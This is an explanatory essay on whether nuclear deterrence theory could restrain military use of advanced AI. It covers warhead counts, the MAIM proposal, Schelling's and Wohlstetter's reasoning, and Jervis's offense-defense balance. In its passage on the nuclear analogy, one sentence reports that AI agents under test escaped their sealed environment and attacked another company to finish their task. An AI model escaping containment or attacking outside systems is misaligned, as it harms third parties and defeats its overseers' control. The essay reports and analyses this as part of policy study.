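# Nuclear Deterrence as a Model for Preventing Military Use of Advanced AI

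## The question and the terms it needs

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of keeping an opponent from attacking by threatening ruinous nuclear retaliation. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military establishment had so far existed chiefly to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, quotes this line in an essay comparing the atomic bomb with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many people credit deterrence for that. Some of them now hope that fear of retaliation could hold back the military use of advanced AI in the same way. Military use here includes the use of highly capable AI systems in intelligence work, planning, targeting, weapons and cyber operations, a much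 wider range of activities than detonating a bomb.

### What deterrence asks of a threat

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the consequences look too severe or the act look too likely to fail. Strategists call the first method deterrence by punishment, which is how the threat of prison deters burglars. A strong lock deters them by making theft likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial.

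Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment. To deter a state, the size of the punishment multiplied by its probability has to exceed what the state would gain from the act. That probability depends on whether the threatening side would notice the act, identify who did it, still have the means to retaliate, and be willing to use them. If the opponent expects any of these conditions to fail, the threat will not deter it, however severe the punishment.

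Compellence is the use of threats to make an opponent do something, or stop something it has already begun. It is usually harder than deterrence, because the opponent has to give up something it already has, often in public. Armed forces have already begun to use AI, so using threats to make them stop would be compellence.

### Nuclear arsenals today

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which announces the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use; the rest were mostly retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI (2026) breaks the estimate down by country:

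| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, gives the same total. The two totals are not independent, since Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also produce SIPRI's figures. In their SIPRI yearbook chapter, *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) warn that the numbers are estimates and that governments are growing more secretive. Official data on American and Russian deployments stopped in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty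 limiting those deployments, expired without a successor.

Russia and the United States own almost 86 percent of all nuclear warheads, and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that are on high alert. Deterrence does not seem to require so many warheads. Kristensen and colleagues observe that no other nuclear-armed state currently sees a need for more than a few hundred, although many of them are adding to their stocks.

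### Four things a threat might prevent

"Deterring AI" can mean at least four different things, and a threat that is plausible against one of them may be absurd against another.

A state might want to stop a rival from building very powerful AI, not just from using it militarily. It would then need to prevent research and training in data centers, done mostly by private companies and possibly years before any military use. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors combine MAIM with nonproliferation of dangerous AI capabilities and a push for national competitiveness. Since the research is well under way, such a threat partly demands that a rival stop what it is already doing, and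 to that extent it is compellence.

Keeping AI out of armed forces is a different aim, and it comes late because they already use AI. In December 2025 the US defense department unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. AI has also reached nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda think it clear, despite the secrecy, that machine learning contributes to many such systems, though they assume that for now it mainly does support work such as predictive maintenance and training simulation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, China and others keep investing in AI because it can greatly amplify a state's power. A supporter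 of arms control could agree with them on that point. A threat cannot deter a rival from adopting systems it already has. It could at most compel the rival to remove them, and the state making the threat would probably be using similar systems itself.

Armed forces might also own such systems and refrain from using them in war, as the nuclear powers have done with their bombs. This is the closest parallel to the nuclear record, but it is also where the technology's breadth causes the most trouble, because the same language model can summarize intercepted messages and propose targets. A punishment proportionate to an AI-planned bombing campaign would be far too severe for using AI to summarize messages.

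The narrowest aim is to prevent one especially dangerous use of AI, such as disabling a rival's nuclear forces. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss this possibility in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Some theorists think that AI could find and destroy all of an adversary's weapons at once, disable its command networks, or strengthen missile defenses enough to blunt its retaliation. Existing nuclear threats already cover such an attack, because a state that sees its arsenal under attack has a strong reason to retaliate while it can. But a completely successful attack would prevent the retaliation that was supposed to deter it, so the threat is weaker against an attack that would succeed than against one that would fail.

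Defense writers already treat these aims separately, sometimes within a few paragraphs. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Peters (2026) wants the US military to use large language models to understand how a crisis might escalate. But he thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably bring more risk than benefit.

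### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Much of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons comes from the people who build AI. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 collects examples. Minval Politika carried the essay in Russian translation, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarizes it in Romanian. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likened himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the bomb. Sam Altman of OpenAI often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, cites similar language from the US government. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission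 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Proposals for governing AI borrow different things from the nuclear age. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. Altman and others favor an inspection agency modeled on the IAEA. Others would revive Cold War arms control and mutual vulnerability to stabilize the race between the United States and China. Only the proposals that rely on mutual vulnerability are about deterrence, and most of the criticism concerns the others.

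The most common objection is that AI is too widespread to control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that tens of firms and several countries develop it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear analogy is a conceptually flawed basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology. The *Foreign Affairs* essay says that inspectors can track and count nuclear material but can track the components of AI far less well. These difficulties are serious for a ban on possession but less serious for a threat against use, because a government can threaten to retaliate for an attack on its power grid without knowing where every chip is.

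Gibbons raises a problem that does apply to deterrence. Nuclear-armed states work hard to keep their weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", a standard that the US defense department calls surety. AI companies make their money by spreading their models as widely as they can, and the harm comes later, through whoever uses them. Control can also fail inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them finish their task. A threat of retaliation needs a recipient who can comply. Governments can comply when the threat concerns their missiles, but it is less clear that they can when it concerns a company's model, or agents that leave their test environment on their own. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, otherwise finds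 Cold War thinking useful but sees the old game theory failing for a similar reason. Its players were humans with a shared instinct to avoid catastrophe, and an AI model that became a player might not have that instinct.

The arrival of superintelligence may also be slower and harder to detect than that of the atomic bomb. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive samples over the following days and weeks. The Modern War Institute essay argues that nobody is likely to have such an instrument for the first superintelligence, and that even the country that built it may be slow to recognize it. Its effects may also come slowly, as those of electricity did. The essay still recommends reading nuclear deterrence theory selectively, because strategic studies probably has no other body of thought as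 rich on mutual vulnerability and escalation. That seems fair if the analogy is used to raise questions, but relying on it for answers is much less safe.

Other critics doubt the nuclear record itself. In 1963 President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, treaties and inspections only partly explain the low number. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get the bomb and did. The essay also cautions against crediting careful management for 81 years without nuclear war, and gives luck a large share of the credit.

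A few writers would drop the comparison or narrow it. Stanford's CISAC warned in *Today's AI Threat* (2024) that equating AI with a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* would group artificial general intelligence with earlier information technologies and study how states succeeded or failed in controlling them. In the October 2026 podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, domestic governance is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

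### The argument against AI deterrence

None of this settles whether threats of retaliation could restrain military AI. Two technologies can differ in a hundred ways and still respond to the same threat, so long as they share the features that make the threat work. The argument against AI deterrence concerns those features:

1. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can prevent the other's retaliation.
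2. It also works because everyone can tell when somebody has used a nuclear weapon.
3. Even with both supports, nuclear deterrence is fragile.
4. Military AI lacks both supports.
5. So deterrence of this kind would not prevent the military use of AI.

The first premise is about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating effect after absorbing a nuclear attack. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why this capability is so hard to take away. An attacker does not know where all the opposing launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not precise and fast enough to destroy the silos before they fire. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* points out that the United States dropped its atomic bombs when nobody else had any, and that once other countries had them, nobody used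 them. That history fits the premise, but it is a single sequence of events that moral revulsion or luck could also explain.

The second premise is that nuclear use has a bright line around it, a boundary so clear that both sides know whether anyone has crossed it.

The conclusion does not strictly need the third premise, that nuclear deterrence is fragile. But the premise strengthens the argument, because if deterrence is shaky where conditions favor it, one should expect less of it where they do not. Recent events can be read as evidence for or against fragility. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, counts the conflict among the events "challenging nuclear deterrence logic". Yet both countries took steps to avoid escalation, as a believer in deterrence would predict.

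The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A nuclear-armed country that suffers an AI-enabled attack still has its missiles, so it can physically retaliate. But it might not be willing to do so over an act that may be small, ambiguous or hard to trace, and any punishment it was willing to carry out might not outweigh what the attacker gained. A defender of AI deterrence could challenge this premise by finding uses of AI that are grave and visible enough to make the threat of retaliation credible.

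The fourth premise also does not fully establish the conclusion. That nuclear deterrence rests on two supports does not prove that every kind of deterrence needs both, and states do deter some conventional attacks with threats far short of annihilation. The conclusion also covers only "deterrence of this kind", meaning deterrence by punishment on the nuclear pattern, so it does not apply to better defenses, which deter by denial. It applies most directly to the use of AI in war. Threats to sabotage a superintelligence project work differently, since they aim to make the project fail, and an AI-enabled strike on nuclear forces would face the nuclear deterrent itself for as long as that deterrent survives.

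## How nuclear deterrence works

A government thinking of attacking a nuclear-armed rival has to compare what it would gain with what it might lose. Let G be the gain from the attack, L the loss if the rival retaliates, and p the probability that the rival does so. The expected loss is p times L, so the government holds back if

G < p × L

Suppose a government values the gain from an attack at 10, in whatever units it uses to compare outcomes, and the harm from nuclear retaliation at 1,000. It then holds back whenever p, the probability of retaliation, is above 10/1,000, or 1%. Even if it is 98% sure of avoiding retaliation, it should not attack. If the harm from retaliation were only 20, as it might be for a limited conventional reprisal, p would have to be above 50% to deter the attack.

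Retaliation requires noticing the attack, identifying the attacker, having weapons left and being willing to use them. Suppose each of these had only a 40% chance, given the ones before it. Then p would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, which is still enough to deter an attack when L is 1,000. If L were 20, each would need a chance of about 84%. A nuclear threat can therefore deter an attacker even when retaliation is too doubtful for a milder threat to work.

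Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimates of all these quantities, so hidden missiles do not deter a leader who thinks they don't exist, and a bluff works if the leader believes it.

The inequality also assumes that a government loses nothing by not attacking, which is sometimes false. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks" in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He imagined Soviet leaders facing defeat in a war on their periphery, a revolt that might spread to Russia, or an American attack. Striking first could then look like the smaller risk. He also pointed out that Russia had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well, so "extinction" was too vague a word for what the Soviets stood to lose. In the numerical example, suppose that the government expects to lose 200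 if it does nothing. Deterrence then requires p × L to exceed 210, so p has to be above 21% instead of 1%. Japan reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when it attacked a much stronger country because the alternatives looked worse.

### Punishment and denial

Punishment raises p or L on the right-hand side of the inequality, while denial lowers the expected gain on the left. If a defense cuts the attack's chance of success to one in ten, a gain of 10 shrinks to an expected gain of 1, and the ordinary losses from fighting may outweigh it.

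Denial has some practical advantages over punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, points out that a state can show its defenses in exercises and demonstrations, but it is harder to show a willingness to punish after an attack. Defenses also remain useful if deterrence fails. A state that relied on a threat of punishment has then been attacked and faces an unpleasant decision about whether to carry out the threat.

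Deterrence by denial works poorly against nuclear attack. A defense that stops nine out of ten conventional bombers may save a city, but a single nuclear warhead can destroy one, so missile defenses would have to be close to perfect. Nuclear powers therefore rely on the threat of punishment.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrent threats are easier to make than compellent ones because they leave the next move to the opponent. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with two cars. A driver who parks across a road makes a deterrent threat, and the other driver must decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves makes a compellent threat. His task is harder because the decision to collide is still his own. Schelling concluded that compellent threats often have to start hurting the opponent at once and continue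 until he gives in, usually hurting the side applying the pressure too.

Compellence also needs a deadline, because an opponent can defeat a demand for action by stalling, whereas a deterrent threat can stand for decades without anybody doing anything. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he would wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, judges this a terrible strategy because the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles in Cuba were ready to fire.

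Slantchev thinks promises usually work better than threats for compellence. If the United States promised North Korea aid in return for dismantling its nuclear program, North Korea would have a reason to offer evidence that it had complied. It might still cheat, so the evidence would have to be hard to fake.

Deterrence is vulnerable to what strategists call salami tactics, in which an opponent takes steps that are each too small to trigger the threatened response but together amount to the forbidden act. Slantchev gives a hypothetical example in which no single Soviet step is clearly an invasion. The Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order after border incidents, and finally close the road to West Berlin.

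American troops in Western Europe were partly an answer to this problem. They served as what strategists call a trip wire. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but the Soviets would have needed a major attack to get past them. Such an attack would have been unmistakable and would have killed many thousands of Americans, so the United States would almost certainly have entered the war.

### Why anyone would retaliate

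Suppose deterrence fails and a country is devastated by a first strike, meaning a nuclear attack made before the other side has used its own nuclear weapons. Firing the surviving missiles would not bring back the dead, and it might provoke the attacker into destroying whatever is left. A leader who cared only about the remaining population would have a good reason not to fire. But if the attacker can foresee this, p is zero before the war starts, and no L is large enough to make up for that.

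Schelling described the purpose of threats of retaliation as "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post". A government wants its opponent to expect retaliation, but would rather never carry it out. The threat is hard to make believable because retaliating will be against the government's interest once deterrence has failed.

A state could make its threat credible by giving up the choice of whether to retaliate. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet machine responds to any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil by contaminating the whole atmosphere, and nobody can switch it off. Such a threat is perfectly credible if the other side knows about it, though in the film the other side doesn't. But Slantchev observes that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite, and a fully automatic system would then start a war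 by itself.

Slantchev uses a small game to show what a state can gain by removing its own option to back down. Two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they fight and each gets −5. In one equilibrium, each state escalates with probability 1/5 and expects −0.2 whether or not it escalates. But if one state first destroys its own means of backing down, and the other sees this, the other will get −5 if it escalates and −1 if it backs down. It therefore backs down, and the first state gets 1. The danger is that both states could destroy their means of backing down at the same time, in which case each gets −5.

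Schelling's best-known answer is the threat that leaves something to chance. A state can threaten to do things that might lead to nuclear war even if nobody wants one, instead of threatening to start one deliberately.

Suppose that protecting an ally is worth 100 to the defender and that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A threat of certain war is hard to believe, because the defender would lose ten times what the ally is worth. A 5% risk of war is an expected loss of only 50, so the defender might well be willing to run it. The aggressor faces the same expected loss, which is far too much if he stands to gain 10. In this example, any risk between 1% and 10% is small enough for the defender to accept and large enough to stop the aggressor. Schelling mentions the same odds of one in twenty and adds that if the aggressor goes ahead anyway, perhaps because the threat came too late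 to stop him, the defender still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding all-out war.

The element of chance has to come from outside the leader's control. A leader who says "we may retaliate" admits that he can still decide not to, and the opponent will guess that he would prefer not to. Once troops are fighting, however, an officer may panic, or one side may misread the other's movements. Decisions also depend on who happens to be in the room. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water" is less convincing than rocking the boat, which might tip over even if the person rocking it doesn't want it to.

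This is also how Schelling understood brinkmanship. He thought the brink of war was like a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, with the two opponents roped together. Nobody on the slope knows exactly how great the danger is, whereas on the cliff edge that people imagine, a leader could stand safely and decide whether to jump. A leader who takes another step down the slope increases the danger for both sides, and he hopes that the opponent will be the first to want to climb back.

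States can also use brinkmanship for compellence, but the risk of war then accumulates for as long as the opponent holds out. A 1% chance of war per week adds up to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so a state using this strategy needs the opponent to comply quickly.

The risk of war has to be real, so states that rely on it will sometimes end up at war. If twenty crises each carried an independent 5% risk of war, the probability of at least one war would be 64%. Surviving a crisis doesn't show that the risk was small, just as, in Schelling's comparison, surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. This makes the theory hard to test against history, because a crisis that ended peacefully could have carried a 1% risk of war or a 30% risk.

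Chance also helps with the original problem of whether a country would retaliate after a devastating attack. The attacker cannot count on facing a perfectly calm government, which might not fire. Survivors might fire out of anger or under standing orders. With G at 10 and L at 1,000, an attack would be worthwhile only if the attacker were more than 99% sure that none of them would fire.

### Seven conditions for a working threat

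The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has turned ideas like these into a checklist. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses it to test the proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. MIRI's analysts wrote the checklist themselves, drawing on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a review of deterrence research. A red line here is a limit that a state declares and threatens to enforce.

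1. The opponent cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The opponent believes that it has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The opponent believes that it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the opponent stands to gain.
7. The opponent responds to costs and benefits.

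A threat to retaliate for a large nuclear attack on one's own country largely satisfies the conditions on this list. Such an attack necessarily crosses the red line, the victim will certainly notice it, and the damage from retaliation would exceed almost any imaginable gain. The means and will to retaliate have needed the most effort. Deterring an attack on another country is harder. MIRI's example is the American attempt to deter China from invading Taiwan, where the red line is the start of a large-scale attack, but the United States deliberately keeps its position ambiguous.

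According to MIRI, deterrence requires only that the opponent take some account of costs and benefits, not that it be perfectly rational. Schelling remarked that threats often fail to control madmen and small children.

The checklist is stricter than the inequality in that a threat must pass separate tests for credibility and for the size of the threatened punishment. The inequality multiplies the two, so a very large punishment can make up for weak credibility, as it does in the nuclear case. But if the deterring state has no chance of detecting a violation, p is zero and the size of the punishment is irrelevant.

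MIRI also finds a drawback in denial. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation, but it may not deter an opponent unless it makes failure almost certain. Delay or somewhat greater losses may not stop a determined opponent.

### Weapons that survive the attack

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country can still retaliate after being attacked. In the 1950s, many Western writers took this ability for granted and thought that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only "an insane adventurer" would attack.

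Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even if the air force dispersed them to ten sites and put each in a shelter that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving the attack would be about one in a million. Rovere had counted the weapons that existed before the attack, but deterrence depends on how many can strike back after it. Wohlstetter thought these two numbers had surprisingly little to do with each other, since one outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

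*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, agreed that a country should base its deterrent on what it would have left after an attack, and concluded that the deterrent must therefore be overwhelming. This doesn't follow, because a force's survival depends on how hard it is to find and destroy, not just on its size.

Surviving an attack is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force. The force must first operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime. When an attack comes, it must survive, its commanders must decide to retaliate and get the order through, and its weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses and destroy targets that may be in shelters. A weapon with an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would have only about a one-in-three chance of clearing them all.

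Shelters could make even the last hurdle high. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If everyone had good blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60 weapons, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand. A few surviving weapons could therefore do far more harm to a city without shelters than to one with them.

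The main types of launcher overcome these hurdles in different ways. Wohlstetter wrote when bombers dominated and several of the missiles were being designed, but his reasoning still explains why a country might want more than one type of launcher.

Silos are underground shelters from which missiles can fire. An attacker can know exactly where they are, so they depend on thick walls, on being far enough apart that one warhead cannot destroy two, and on being ready at all times. Wohlstetter expected missiles protected this way to do well even against an attack from nearby submarines that gave almost no warning. Silos become less safe as the attacker's missiles become more accurate.

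Submarines survive because the attacker doesn't know where they are, but getting the order to fire to them is difficult. An enemy may jam long-distance communications or destroy the centers that send the messages, leaving a crew unaware of the war and unable to retaliate.

Missiles on trucks also survive by moving and hiding, but they travel on public roads in peacetime, which can lead to accidents and political objections. Wohlstetter worried that dispersing the weapons would also disperse control over them.

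Bombers are very vulnerable on the ground. Wohlstetter found that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs, although many people in 1958 believed that a third of the force was always in the air and ready for combat. But bombers give a government time to think, because it can send them up on an uncertain warning with orders to turn back unless they receive a further command. It cannot reliably recall a missile, so it has to wait for better evidence before launching one.

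Money was better spent on hiding or sheltering the weapons than on buying more bombers, which alone would not have solved the problem. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about $16 million might destroy it at its base. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

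Two rivals are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each has a second-strike capability against the other. Neither can protect itself by attacking first, however many weapons it has.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an attacker tries to destroy all 100 of a country's launchers. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, a counterforce attack. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37%.

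An attacker with a 37% chance of complete success must also weigh the 63% chance that at least one launcher survives. Suppose every surviving launcher fires and does damage worth 200, so that five survivors do the 1,000 of the earlier example.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Attacker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 1,000 |
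| 99% | 1 | 37% | 200 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 20 |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% | 10 |

An attacker who would gain 10 needs a probability above 99.95% of destroying each launcher for the attack to be worthwhile. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that the defender will fire the surviving launchers, 99.5% is enough. Both are very high standards for a military operation that nobody has ever tried.

The same arithmetic shows why the number of launchers matters less than each one's chance of surviving. Ten launchers with a 50% chance of surviving leave five on average, and so do 100 launchers with a 5% chance. The chance of losing every launcher is about 0.1% for the smaller force and 0.6% for the larger one.

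All of this assumes that each launcher survives independently of the others. That is reasonable if launchers survive for unrelated reasons, such as one attacking missile missing its silo and another failing in flight, but wrong if a single breakthrough could expose every launcher at once. For example, the attacker might steal data on all their locations or find a new way to track them, perhaps with the help of AI.

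Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has such a breakthrough and can destroy everything, and that otherwise the 95% figure still holds. The average number of surviving launchers hardly changes, falling from 5 to 4.5, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 10.5%. Building another 100 launchers of the same type would barely help. It would cut the chance of total loss without the breakthrough to about 0.004%, but an attacker with the breakthrough could still destroy all 200.

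Different types of launcher help much more. If a country has silos, submarines and mobile missiles, and an attacker needs a separate breakthrough to threaten each, with a 10% chance of achieving each one, the chance of achieving all three is 0.1%. Even this calculation assumes that the breakthroughs are independent. All three types may rely on orders from the same leaders over the same network, in which case an attacker who could disable that network could block those orders without finding the submarines.

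The attacker would also have to be confident that his breakthrough will work, and he can hardly rehearse the attack to find out. If it fails, he faces about five surviving launchers and a loss of 1,000. If success brings a gain of 10, he needs to be more than 99% sure that it will work. But if he expects to lose 200 by waiting, being about 79% sure is enough.

Some military commentators in the 1950s took comfort from this kind of uncertainty, but Wohlstetter thought they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker can study the defender's forces for years, keep its own capabilities secret, and choose to strike when those forces are weakest. The defender may not know that its launchers are exposed.

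## The offense-defense balance behind nuclear deterrence

The offense-defense balance is how easy or cheap attacking is compared with defending, given the technology and geography of the time. Nuclear deterrence depends on it in two ways. A retaliatory force survives only if hiding or sheltering launchers is easier than destroying them, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter a country that can shoot down the missiles the surviving launchers fire.

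The best-known account of the offense-defense balance is "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. The security dilemma is that a state which arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbors less secure, even if it has no wish to attack them. The neighbors then arm too, and the first state may end up no safer. Jervis thought the dilemma was much worse in some periods than in others, depending on whether offense or defense had the advantage and whether states could tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

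### Jervis's two variables

Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He considered how much a state must spend on defense to offset its opponent's spending on offense, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait and defend.

In terms of money, the balance depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, the state can offset a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival can answer that with $25 million, and the race soon ends. If it takes two dollars, the spending goes from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million and keeps growing.

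Timing matters most in a crisis. In 1914 most European leaders believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so they hurried to mobilize. They felt no such pressure to use their navies, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would protect a fleet in harbor. The leaders were wrong about armies, since trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

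Geography can help the defender as much as weapons do. In 1903 Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, argued that Russia could not use its superior numbers against British India as long as Afghanistan had few roads and no railroads. Russia wanted the same kind of protection and sought assurances that Britain would not build threatening railroads in its part of Persia.

Jervis's other variable is whether offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade, so a state that relies on them can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without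 them to cover its advancing troops. Jervis accepted that no definition cleanly separates the two kinds of weapon, but he thought that rough comparisons were often possible.

When offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognize each other and get some warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive weapons. They can also agree to limit those weapons. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Neither navy could then easily attack the other near its home waters.

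### The four situations

Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look the same | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays | A mild security dilemma: states alarm each other somewhat, but all can be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

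He thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous situation, mostly because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. Most of history fits the mild security dilemma, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies that defend a country can also invade others.

Nuclear forces can produce any of the four cases. The doubly dangerous case arises if both sides depend on exposed missiles that carry several warheads each. One missile can destroy several of the enemy's, so whoever fires first gains a great deal. If the missiles sit in strong silos and carry one warhead each, an attacker uses up more than one missile for each one it destroys, and the defense has the advantage even though the two forces look alike.

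Jervis's doubly stable case was two countries that both relied on submarines neither could find. Submarine missiles are of little use for hunting submarines, so each country could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. If a country learned to find submarines reliably, offense would have the advantage again, though a country could still show good intentions by not building the equipment to do so. Jervis also assumed that submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, which was reasonable in 1978. Modern ones are accurate enough to threaten missile silos, so a submarine fleet is no longer so clearly defensive.

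### Why a world of exposed cities counts as favoring defense

Jervis counted a world in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack as equivalent to one in which defense has the advantage. This use of "defense" can be confusing, because in the ordinary sense nuclear weapons favor offense more than any other weapon in history, and Jervis agreed that defending cities against them was impossible.

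He reasoned that states in such a world can protect themselves without being able to conquer anyone. Security is fairly cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Both sides can have a second-strike capability at the same time, and neither has to match every missile the other builds. Neither gains from striking first in a crisis. Strong fortresses would bring the same benefits, though by completely different means.

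Nuclear deterrence requires that each side be able to protect its retaliatory forces but not its cities. If the forces are also vulnerable, each side is tempted to strike first. If both sides could protect their cities, neither could threaten the other with ruin, and they might go back to fighting conventional wars. If only one side could protect its cities, it could threaten the other without fear of retaliation.

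A weapon's effect on deterrence can therefore be the opposite of what its usual label suggests. Missile interceptors around a country's cities are offensive in Jervis's sense because they weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, while interceptors around its missile silos are defensive because they strengthen its own ability to retaliate without protecting its cities. For this reason, some supporters of arms control in the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile fields.

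### How a shield can make war more likely

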